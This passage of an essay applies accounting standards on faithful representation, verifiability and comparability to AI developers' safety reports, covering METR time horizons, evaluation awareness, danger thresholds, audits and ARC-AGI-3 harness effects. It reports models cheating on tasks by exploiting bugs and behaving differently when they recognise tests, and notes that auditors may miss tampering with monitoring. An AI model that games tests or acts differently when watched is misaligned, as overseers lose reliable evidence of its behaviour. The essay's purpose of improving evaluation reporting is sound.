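These figures measure different things. The 11.3-hour estimate is for tasks the model completes within the rules, and it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have managed the work honestly. The estimate of more than 270 hours is for getting a passing mark by any means. It probably overstates the model's skill as a programmer, but it may interest readers worried about models getting round restrictions. The 71-hour estimate uses only the honest attempts, and METR had none for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

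The confidence intervals do not cover the choice of scoring rule. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" would think the true value was uncertain by a factor of about eight, but changing the rule multiplies the estimate by more than twenty. (Scatter from chance and bias from the method are separate problems, and a formula exists for telling them apart.)

METR published all three estimates, explained its rule and stated that none of them was a robust measurement. By FASB's definition, that is a largely faithful account even if none of the estimates is close to the truth. A developer that quoted only the 11.3 hours as "the model's time horizon" would be giving an unfaithful description, even though the figure is a real result. The choice of estimate would also affect the model's ranking. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and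 below Claude Mythos.

FASB also requires a suitable method, and METR's figures meet this requirement less well. A set of tasks that a model can pass by exploiting bugs is not well suited to measuring that model, and METR regards the tasks as unreliable for horizons as long as 270 hours. Disclosing a method's limits does not make it suitable, because then a developer could publish any number with a disclaimer.

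### When an estimate is too uncertain

The interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from less than two working days to about five and a half years of full-time work, so it rules out very little. The two accounting boards give different reasons why such an estimate may be of little use.

FASB treats extreme uncertainty as a problem of relevance, because readers can do little with such an estimate even if the company has described it perfectly. The IASB treats it as a problem of faithful representation. In its view, the uncertainty may be so great that even a careful explanation does not make the estimate faithful enough, and the company may then do better to report something less relevant that it can estimate with more confidence. The IASB proposed FASB's approach in a 2015 draft but later changed its mind.

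On FASB's view, METR described the 71-hour estimate faithfully, but readers can learn little from it. On the IASB's view, the estimate may not be faithful enough, however candid METR was. FASB's approach is better for safety reports in one respect, because it separates the testers' honesty from the state of the science. But it could also tempt a developer to call a very uncertain estimate irrelevant and drop the subject. How much work a model can do alone matters just as much to readers when nobody can measure it, so the developer should report that the measurement failed and use the next best evidence.

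METR looked at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion depends partly on evidence from the company whose model METR was assessing, and readers should not treat it as a finding from the time-horizon test.

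### Substance over form: tests that models recognise

Suppose a company sells a warehouse for $10 million and agrees to buy it back a year later for $11 million. Legally this is a sale, but in substance the company has borrowed $10 million at 10 per cent interest. AASB's *Conceptual Framework*, the Australian edition of the IASB's text, requires companies to represent the substance of the transaction. FASB agrees, but leaves the requirement out of its definition of faithful representation because it considers it redundant, since a description of the legal form alone could not be faithful when the substance differs.

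Behaviour tests can have a similar gap between form and substance. A report records what a model did in a test, but readers want to know what it will do in use. If the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and changes its behaviour, the report can mislead readers about the model even when every recorded result is correct.

The most direct recent comparison of models' behaviour in tests and in real use comes from OpenAI, which discussed it in *How we measure alignment*, a post from early December 2026. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos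 de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The models were more suspicious in the test. Their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test attempts, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. But the model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded in only 22.8 per cent, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases were only approximately matched and that six models are a small sample.

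An experiment on an Anthropic model had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one artificial environment. Still, the two studies suggest that readers cannot correct for evaluation awareness by always assuming that a model behaves better, or worse, in tests.

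Anthropic publishes a measure of how often evaluation awareness is linked to a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes its figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator reviewed transcripts from automated behaviour tests, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. The description is therefore incomplete in the respect that matters most for interpreting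 the other results.

A high rate of test awareness does not prove that the results are wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that behaviour changes little when reasoning models say they are in a test, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being in a test so often. Measured rates may also be too low. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

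Developers could do more to describe the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular benchmark as a test, and a developer could print that measurement beside each result. It could also repeat peralice's comparison on its own tests. However, a developer often cannot know before release how its model will behave in use, whereas an accountant can discover the loan by reading the buy-back contract. The developer can still avoid presenting test results as rates of real-world behaviour. OpenAI moved in this direction when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

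Test results may still be faithful for a more modest purpose. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking them even though it misjudged how often each would succeed.

### Neutrality and prudence

Accountants traditionally leaned towards pessimism because they expected managers to be optimistic. Both boards removed prudence from their frameworks in 2010 because they thought it conflicted with neutrality. FASB argued that telling preparers to be prudent is likely to produce bias, and that pessimism in one year often leads to inflated results in a later one. For example, a shop might have goods that cost $100,000 and that it will sell next year for $110,000. If it values them at $70,000 as a precaution, it reports a loss of $30,000 this year and a profit of $40,000 next year. Accurate figures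 would be no loss this year and a profit of $10,000 next year, so investors see a recovery that didn't happen.

Some respondents replied that a cautious bias can be useful. Others thought neutrality was impossible because financial reports are meant to influence decisions. FASB answered that a report is biased if it steers users towards a predetermined action, and that many users acting on the same information is not evidence of bias.

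The IASB brought prudence back in 2018 because removing it had caused confusion and because managers may have a natural bias towards optimism. Under the definition in the AASB's edition, a company may neither overstate nor understate its assets. The IASB rejected a general rule that gains need stronger evidence than losses, although individual standards may still require this. The FASB still leaves prudence out of its framework.

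Both boards forbid deliberate bias, so they differ less in practice than their dispute suggests. The IASB also warns about where bias is likely to come from. That warning fits AI developers, whose staff have incentives to be optimistic about the safety of a model they want to release. Following it means checking reassuring results with particular care, without exaggerating the danger.

### Danger levels assigned as a precaution

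Developers' safety frameworks divide dangerous capabilities into levels. A developer may place a model at a higher level either because it found the capability or because it could not rule the capability out.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a finding of the former kind when it states that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said that a model would meet this threshold if it could either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A reader who trusts OpenAI can infer from the label that Astra can do at least one of these things.

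Anthropic's "cannot rule out" decision on Claude Opus 4 shows which protections the model has and that Anthropic was uncertain, but it does not establish that the model can give dangerous help with weapons.

A developer might apply its stricter level whenever it sees at least a 10 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Models with chances of 10, 50 and 95 per cent would then all get the same label. That may be a sensible safety policy, because unnecessary safeguards usually do far less harm than a disaster. But as a description, the label leaves out most of what the staff believe. If the 10 per cent model comes out one year and the 95 per cent model the next, readers will see no change, even though the newer model almost certainly has the capability. The shop's investors had a similar problem, because an earlier precaution distorted the change they saw.

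Whether a developer "cannot rule out" something also depends on how hard it tried. A company could use the phrase after running an expensive trial and getting a borderline result, or without running the trial at all, so readers need to know which happened.

Readers also need to know what would have changed a developer's decision, including a decision that a model has not reached a threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, though no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, readers cannot tell how close the model came to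 it.

Developers can also be cautious selectively. thezvi disputes Anthropic's judgement, in the same system card, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate was for another internal model, but thezvi considers that model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2. If a developer treats one threshold as crossed because it "cannot rule out" that it has been, but requires proof for another, it could defend each decision separately and still give a biased picture overall.

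The best argument for precautionary labels is that many readers look only at the label, and that underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. But an overstated label might lead a government to prepare for the wrong threat, and readers who see several alarming labels followed by nothing may ignore the one that reports a real finding. A developer can avoid most of these problems by being cautious in its safeguards and neutral in its description. For example, it could write that it puts the chance that the model has the capability at 10 to 30 per cent, and has protected the model as if it did.

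## Verifiability and agreement among independent observers

If a developer puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 10 to 30 per cent, readers cannot tell from that statement alone whether the estimate is honest. Verifiability gives them some assurance. FASB defines information as verifiable if different knowledgeable and independent observers could reach a consensus, though not necessarily complete agreement, that it is faithful. Observers can verify a range of amounts and the associated probabilities as well as a single number, so a wide range does not in itself make the developer's estimate unverifiable.

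### Direct and indirect verification

Direct verification means observing the thing itself, as when an auditor counts the cash in a till. Indirect verification means checking the inputs to a calculation and redoing it by the same method. Suppose a shop reports $1,300 of unsold lamps and assumes that it sells the oldest ones first. An auditor counts 100 lamps in the storeroom. The invoices show that the shop bought the latest 60 at $15 each and the 40 before those at $10, so the auditor also gets $1,300. This confirms the inputs and the arithmetic, but it does not show that "oldest first" was the best assumption.

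Outsiders could verify a safety report's results directly or indirectly. A tester who puts the same questions to the same model verifies its score directly. One who receives the model's saved answers, marks them again and recalculates the average verifies the score indirectly. The indirect check would catch careless marking but not poor prompting by the developer, because the second marker would see the same poor answers.

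Some forward-looking information is impossible to verify until a later period, if ever. FASB says that a company would then normally need to disclose its assumptions, how it compiled the information, and whatever else supports it, so that users can decide whether to rely on it. The risk judgement in a safety report is this kind of information. A developer that considers its model safe to sell may be assuming that nobody will steal the weights and that its monitoring will keep catching most misuse. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion on the day of release, but if the developer wrote down its assumptions, they can check some of them then and see a year later which ones held.

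### Why verifiability became an enhancing characteristic

FASB's 1980 statement, *Qualitative Characteristics of Accounting Information*, treated verifiability as part of reliability. In 2006, FASB and the IASB proposed making it an aspect of faithful representation. Some respondents objected that preparers might then have to leave out information that nobody could readily verify, including estimates of future cash flows, how long equipment will last and what it will sell for when it is retired.

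For example, a company buys a van for $50,000, expects to use it for eight years and expects to sell it for $10,000. It therefore records a cost of $5,000 a year. Anyone can check the $50,000 against the receipt, but the eight years and the $10,000 are estimates that can't be checked until the company sells the van. If the company had to leave them out, it could not spread the cost over the years it uses the van, and its accounts would be less useful.

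The boards accepted the objection and made verifiability an enhancing characteristic, which FASB calls very desirable but not necessarily required. Information that nobody can verify may still be useful, but users are likely to treat it more cautiously because it has a greater risk of misrepresenting what it describes.

The same reasoning applies to safety reports. If developers could publish only what outsiders can verify, they would have to omit their risk judgements and most of what they know about how criminals might use a model, leaving mostly test scores. Ranking verifiability below faithful representation does have a drawback, since a developer can publish a claim that nobody can check and still call it faithful.

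### Agreement and accuracy

In 1980, FASB defined verifiability as a high degree of consensus among independent measurers using the same methods. The present definition is stricter because it requires agreement that a description is faithful, rather than agreement on a number, which people can reach by all using the same bad method and getting the same wrong result.

The accountants Yuji Ijiri and Robert Jaedicke gave a formula for the difference in 1966. Suppose *n* observers measure something, *xᵢ* is the figure from observer *i*, *x̄* is the average of their figures, and *x\** is the value the user needs. Then:

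(1/*n*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *x\**)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² + (*x̄* − *x\**)²

The left side is the total error, the average squared distance between the observers' figures and the value needed. The first term on the right is the scatter, which measures how much the observers disagree. The last term is the square of the bias, where the bias is the distance between the observers' average and the value needed.

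The formula follows from writing each observer's error as (*xᵢ* − *x̄*) + (*x̄* − *x\**), squaring it and taking the average. The middle term of the square, 2(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*x̄* − *x\**), averages to zero because the observers' deviations from their own average cancel out. Ijiri and Jaedicke equated low scatter with objectivity and low total error with reliability, which gave "reliability" yet another meaning.

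In an invented example, readers want to know what percentage of a set of hacking tasks a skilled attacker could complete with a new model, and the true figure is 60 percent. Five testers make a weak effort at elicitation, giving the model one attempt at each task and no tools. Five others make a strong effort, and each builds their own tools for the model.

| | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
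|---|---|---|
| Scores (per cent) | 38, 40, 40, 41, 41 | 45, 55, 60, 65, 75 |
| Average | 40 | 60 |
| Scatter | 1.2 | 100 |
| Squared bias | 400 | 0 |
| Total error | 401.2 | 100 |

The square roots of the total errors are about 20 percentage points for the weak testers and 10 for the strong ones. The weak testers agree almost perfectly, so their figure is far more verifiable in the 1980 sense, but it answers the readers' question much less faithfully. Even the worst of the strong testers, at 45 and 75, are closer to 60 than the best of the weak ones, at 41.

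Adding testers would help only the strong group. Their errors would tend to cancel, so the average of 50 of them would probably be very close to 60, whereas 50 weak testers would still average about 40. Testers may also agree because they trained in the same place or use the same software. To check for this, every tester could use both methods. If they all get about 40 with one and 60 with the other, the gap comes from the method.

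The weak method's one possible use is to measure improvement from one model to the next. If it understates every model's score by 20 points, it will measure that improvement correctly. But a newer model may benefit more from good tools than an older one did, in which case the bias will grow and the method will understate the improvement.

The formula is seriously limited in practice because nobody writing or reading a real report knows *x\**. Readers can see the scatter if the developer publishes it, but they cannot see the bias, so five scores close to 40 look like strong evidence whether or not they are biased. FASB says the boards have not found any way to quantify how faithful a representation is. Readers of capability tests are slightly better off, because poor elicitation usually lowers a score. If another team gets a much higher score with better methods, without letting the model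 cheat, the earlier score was probably too low.

Observers therefore need to know the method as well as the score. If they learned that the weak testers had allowed one attempt and no tools, they could agree that 40 per cent faithfully described what the model did under those conditions, but they would not agree that it faithfully described what an attacker could do with the model.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

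McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out the details a developer should publish about its tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Their standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and it has six parts:

| Part | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
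| Relevance to a threat | The danger in question, which results would establish or rule out a worrying capability, and a sample question with the model's response |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, the origin and quality control of the marking criteria, who or what did the marking, and how far markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to bring out its best performance |
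| Model's results | Typical or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison with people | Who took part, how the developer recruited them, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's; otherwise, why such a comparison was unsuitable and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would prove it wrong and whether the developer fixed this in advance, predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

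Several of these items would have helped readers of the invented hacking test. Readers could have used the number of runs and the agreement between markers to assess the scatter, and the elicitation details and the results under other conditions to help judge the bias. However, McCaslin and colleagues say the standard addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. The weak testers could therefore satisfy every item on the list by describing their poor method accurately.

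McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why the details matter. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it converted ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but someone who ran the published version would probably get a different score and, without good documentation, couldn't tell whether the difference came from the model or the test.

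Third parties can also use STREAM as a scoring rubric. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) compares it with the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in the spring of 2025, before the standard existed, so the comparison shows what developers chose to disclose without it. Reed et al. picked reports with some of the most detailed documentation available, so the typical report would presumably do worse.

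Outside testers can supply some of these details. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release OpenAI model on VCT, a set of questions about virology methods that could be used for good or harm. It reported that the model scored 52.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.3 points, over at least ten runs, refused nothing and beat every expert who took the test. Another team with access to the same version and questions could therefore try to reproduce the score. The small margin shows that repeated runs gave similar scores, but not how much better the model could do with other prompting. Readers would also want to know how the version tested, "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2", differed from the model that went on sale.

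Even with full disclosure under STREAM, outsiders could not repeat every test, because some tests depend on private model versions, software or questions. Some details are also too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that party in the safety report.

### Matching each claim to the evidence it needs

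Different claims need different evidence, and a May 2026 proposal works through what each would require. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, address papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Their analysis applies equally well to companies' own reports, from which many such claims come. They list five types of claim, with the material that someone would need to evaluate each and what is usually missing:

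| Type of claim | Example | Material needed | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging procedure, model version, scoring rules | Prompts and instructions to raters |
| Improvement from training | Training cuts toxic outputs by 80 per cent | Training settings, reward model, test software, the model before training | Reward model and test software |
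| Attack by outside testers | Testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | Procedure, threshold and reasons for it, scope of the tests | Procedure and reasons for the threshold |
| Control | The model refuses 99 per cent of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

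The first claim is the easiest to check, since anyone with the prompts and the model can count refusals. Nobody can check the last one by counting, because "low" is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that evidence tends to be hardest to obtain for the claims with the most serious consequences. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and another British centre published their own evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety, and Anthropic had redacted important sections of its risk report.

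Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper and say which material supports it and who may see that material. They would also describe the system they had tested, the test environment, the other software involved and the remaining uncertainty. A claim could have one of three levels of disclosure:

- *Public:* the authors release enough for anyone to rerun the test, and the claim carries its full weight.
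- *Controlled:* publication would be dangerous but confidential review is feasible, so a panel or approved auditor examines the material. The claim then has strong but qualified support.
- *Restricted:* even confidential review is impossible. The authors may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper publicly claims that training raised the model's refusal rate on a published set of dangerous prompts from 71 to 94 per cent, an increase of 23 points with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19.4 to 26.7. Under controlled disclosure, it claims that the model stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 private prompts. It also mentions, only as context, a restricted finding that 90 days of monitoring suggested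 no escalation in incidents.

The claim about the weapons threshold has the same weakness as the weak testers' result. The invented authors say that they used only "zero-shot" elicitation (a bare request without worked examples) and gave the model no software to help it carry out longer tasks. A panel could rerun all 2,400 prompts, get the same score and still learn little about whether a determined attacker could get the model past the threshold. The scope statement at least lets readers see this limitation. A panel that checked only whether the number was reproducible might approve the claim, but a good panel would insist on stronger elicitation or a narrower claim.

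### Verification by people with confidential access

The objection is that outsiders cannot verify the most important claims without confidential access. Test questions about weapons may themselves teach something dangerous, and a model without its safeguards is too risky to hand out. An outsider may therefore be able to check that a model refuses crude requests, but not whether it could help an expert.

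Investors likewise never see a company's ledgers or contracts, and they rely on auditors who do. The definition of verifiability refers to knowledgeable and independent observers, and it does not require every reader to be one. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar reply, citing medical ethics boards and classified peer review. They think the test is whether a qualified independent party can scrutinise the material. If nobody can, the developer should narrow its claim.

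They cite Miles Brundage and colleagues, who in 2026 proposed audits of whole companies at four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level gives auditors more access and readers more reason for confidence:

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with some filters off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment |
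| 2: moderate | At least several months | Some of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; the power to remove all safeguards; safety documents, decision records and interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | The full internals of every model; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
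| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all the company's systems, checks on its hardware and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors can run their own tests on a model but take most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, they also repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model it tested is the one it deployed. The second check addresses a common error, in which an audit is right about one version of a model but customers or the company's own staff use another. Level 2 auditors can also detect when a company has selected its most favourable results.

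Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and higher levels would cost several million dollars a year. When they wrote, they considered only level 1 achievable and thought level 4 infeasible with existing technology. Readers are therefore unlikely to be protected in the next few years against a developer that sets out to deceive its auditors.

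Critics also worry that confidential reviewers will leak secrets or become too close to the companies. Few people are qualified for the work, and many have ties to the developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit their panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, give them fixed three-year terms, exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years, and log all access. These rules are sensible, but they further reduce the number of eligible reviewers. The pilot would also cover at most five papers per conference. A developer can avoid the conference entirely by publishing on its own website, as it normally does with a safety report. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. Companies do want it for their research papers, but that gives them little reason to submit a system card. A legal audit requirement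 would be more effective for safety reports. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor refused access without a good reason should draw an unfavourable conclusion, which would make secrecy less attractive.

Even a well-run confidential review usually produces one opinion, but FASB's definition depends on consensus among different observers. A developer could come closer to meeting it by giving two teams the same access, letting each choose its own elicitation methods, and publishing both results. If one team reported 40 per cent on the hacking tasks and the other 60, readers would learn that the method mattered, which they could not learn from a single auditor confirming the developer's 40 per cent.

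## Comparability and consistency across models, developers and versions

FASB defines comparability as the characteristic that enables users to identify and understand similarities and differences among items. Unlike the other characteristics, which can apply to a single figure, it requires at least two. If two teams report 40 and 60 per cent for the same model, readers know that the gap comes from the testing, but if the figures are for different models, the gap could come from the models, the testing or both, and readers need comparability to tell which.

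Users of reports need comparable information because they choose between alternatives. An investor chooses between two companies, or between keeping and selling one company's shares. Similarly, a hospital may choose between two developers' models, and a government may want to know whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's.

### Consistency and uniformity

Consistency means using the same method for the same item, from year to year or across companies. In FASB's terms, comparability is the goal and consistency helps achieve it. Uniformity differs from comparability because it can make unlike things look alike.

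Suppose a courier and a florist each buy a van for $40,000. The courier's van will last four years and the florist's eight, and neither will be worth anything at the end. If both firms spread the price over the van's expected life, they are using a consistent method, and they report yearly costs of $10,000 and $5,000. If a rule required every firm to spread the price over six years, both would report about $6,667, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the two vans cost the same per year to own.

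FASB expects faithful descriptions of similar things to be somewhat comparable without further effort. It also warns that permitting several methods for the same thing reduces comparability, even if each method produces a faithful description.

The boards' earlier frameworks differed on how much comparability matters. The international framework of 1989 ranked it equal to relevance and reliability, while FASB's 1980 text ranked it below them. The joint chapter of 2010 kept FASB's lower ranking. Relevant and faithful information is useful even when readers cannot easily compare it with anything, but comparable information may mislead if it is unfaithful. Despite the lower rank, FASB calls comparability one of the main reasons for having accounting standards.

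The 2010 accounting framework ranks comparability below relevance, and that ranking suits safety reports. If every developer gave its model the same easy biology quiz, the scores would be comparable, but readers would learn almost nothing from them about whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Two results can carry the same test name and come from different methods. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Testers run it with a harness, which is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model on two harnesses. These are some of the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

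| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did, as Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

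OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from the record of its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of that record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent.

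OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9 per cent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, and TNW's own launch coverage, compared this with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about 8 times as high as Sol, a very large improvement, but the mixed comparison made it look like 13 times.

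It is harder to settle which harness makes models more comparable. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, so its method is consistent. But some developers may train their models to rely on saved reasoning more than others do. A harness that discards the reasoning would then lower those models' scores most, and the scores would partly reflect how the models were trained, much as the six-year rule hid the difference between the vans. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings in its own products, but it has an obvious interest in higher scores. If each developer supplied its own harness, the scores would also reflect how much engineering went into each harness.

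ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them, which works well for a general leaderboard. In a safety report, the result with the developer's best settings is usually more relevant, because a criminal would use whichever settings worked best. If a developer set a danger threshold of 80 per cent on a test that behaved like this one, the same model would be well below it on one harness and well above it on the other.

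### Biology results from two developers

Dangerous-capability results from different developers often don't even share a test. SecureBio's test of a pre-release OpenAI model and Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 both concern biology, but they measured different things:

| | OpenAI model | Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | 52.0 per cent on questions about virology methods | 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, by the graders' estimate |
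| **Threshold** | OpenAI's own levels, such as High and Critical | Anthropic's own numbered thresholds, such as CB-2 |
| **Elicitation** | At least ten runs through a fixed set of questions | People working with the model on a longer exercise |
| **Safeguards** | The version tested refused nothing | Anthropic sells the same underlying model with two different sets of safeguards |

Readers can compare Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's measure, and they could compare two OpenAI models on the virology questions. But they cannot convert 52 per cent into working days, so they cannot tell which company's model would help an attacker more. The thresholds do not help either, because each company defines its own, and a model below Anthropic's CB-2 could be above or below one of OpenAI's levels.

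Fuller disclosure of methods, such as STREAM requires, would make these differences easier to see but would not remove them. An outside tester could do more by giving both companies' models the same questions, with the same elicitation effort and the safeguards off. Both companies could still keep their own tests.

### Restating past figures

A comparison over time can fail because a company changed its method between reports. Accountants deal with this problem in IAS 8, whose full title is IASB's *Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*. (It will become "Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements" under changes that take effect in 2027, according to BDO's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*.) The standard distinguishes between three kinds of change:

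| Change | Example | Past figures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A shop stops assuming that it sells its oldest lamps first and uses their average cost | Recalculate as if the new method had always applied |
| Estimate | A company learns that its van will last ten years, where it had expected eight | Leave alone and use the new estimate from now on |
| Error | A company finds an invoice that it had overlooked | Correct as if the error had never happened |

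A company may change an accounting policy only if a standard requires it or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. When it changes a policy voluntarily, it must describe the change, give its reasons and state the effect on each line of the accounts for each past period shown, as far as practicable. When it corrects an error, it must describe the error and state the amount of the correction.

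Until 2003, companies could also correct a past error by leaving the past figures alone and including the whole correction in the current year's profit. Suppose a company reported profits of $10 million and $11 million in its last two years, then discovers that it overlooked $1 million of costs in each. This year it earns $11 million. Restating the past figures gives a series of 9, 10 and 11. Under the old option, the company could instead subtract the full $2 million from this year's profit, and the resulting series of 10, 11 and 9 would show a sudden fall in a business that was growing steadily.

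The IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 8* (2022) explains that restated figures are comparable with current ones and most useful for analysing trends. Some respondents objected that correcting old accounts relies unfairly on hindsight. The board replied that an error is, by definition, a failure to use information that was available at the time and reasonably obtainable by the company. It also rejected an exemption for companies that found restatement too costly, because companies would apply such a subjective test differently. A company is exempt only if it cannot restate after making every reasonable effort.

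The definition of an error helps in judging old capability tests. Suppose a developer reported that a model completed 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and a better prompting method later raises the same model's score to 60 per cent. The developer made an error if the better method was in common use at the time of the first test. If the method was invented later, there was no error, and under IAS 8 the 60 per cent would probably count as a new estimate and the old figure would stand.

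A standard for safety reports could be stricter on this point. Readers who want to know how much the next model has improved need both models' scores on the new method, whether or not anyone made a mistake. A developer that has kept last year's model can run it again, whereas a company cannot repeat last year to see how its estimates would have turned out. Each of ARC Prize's runs with Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, which is not trivial but is small compared with the other costs of developing such a model.

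### METR's March 2026 correction

METR had to correct past figures in March 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

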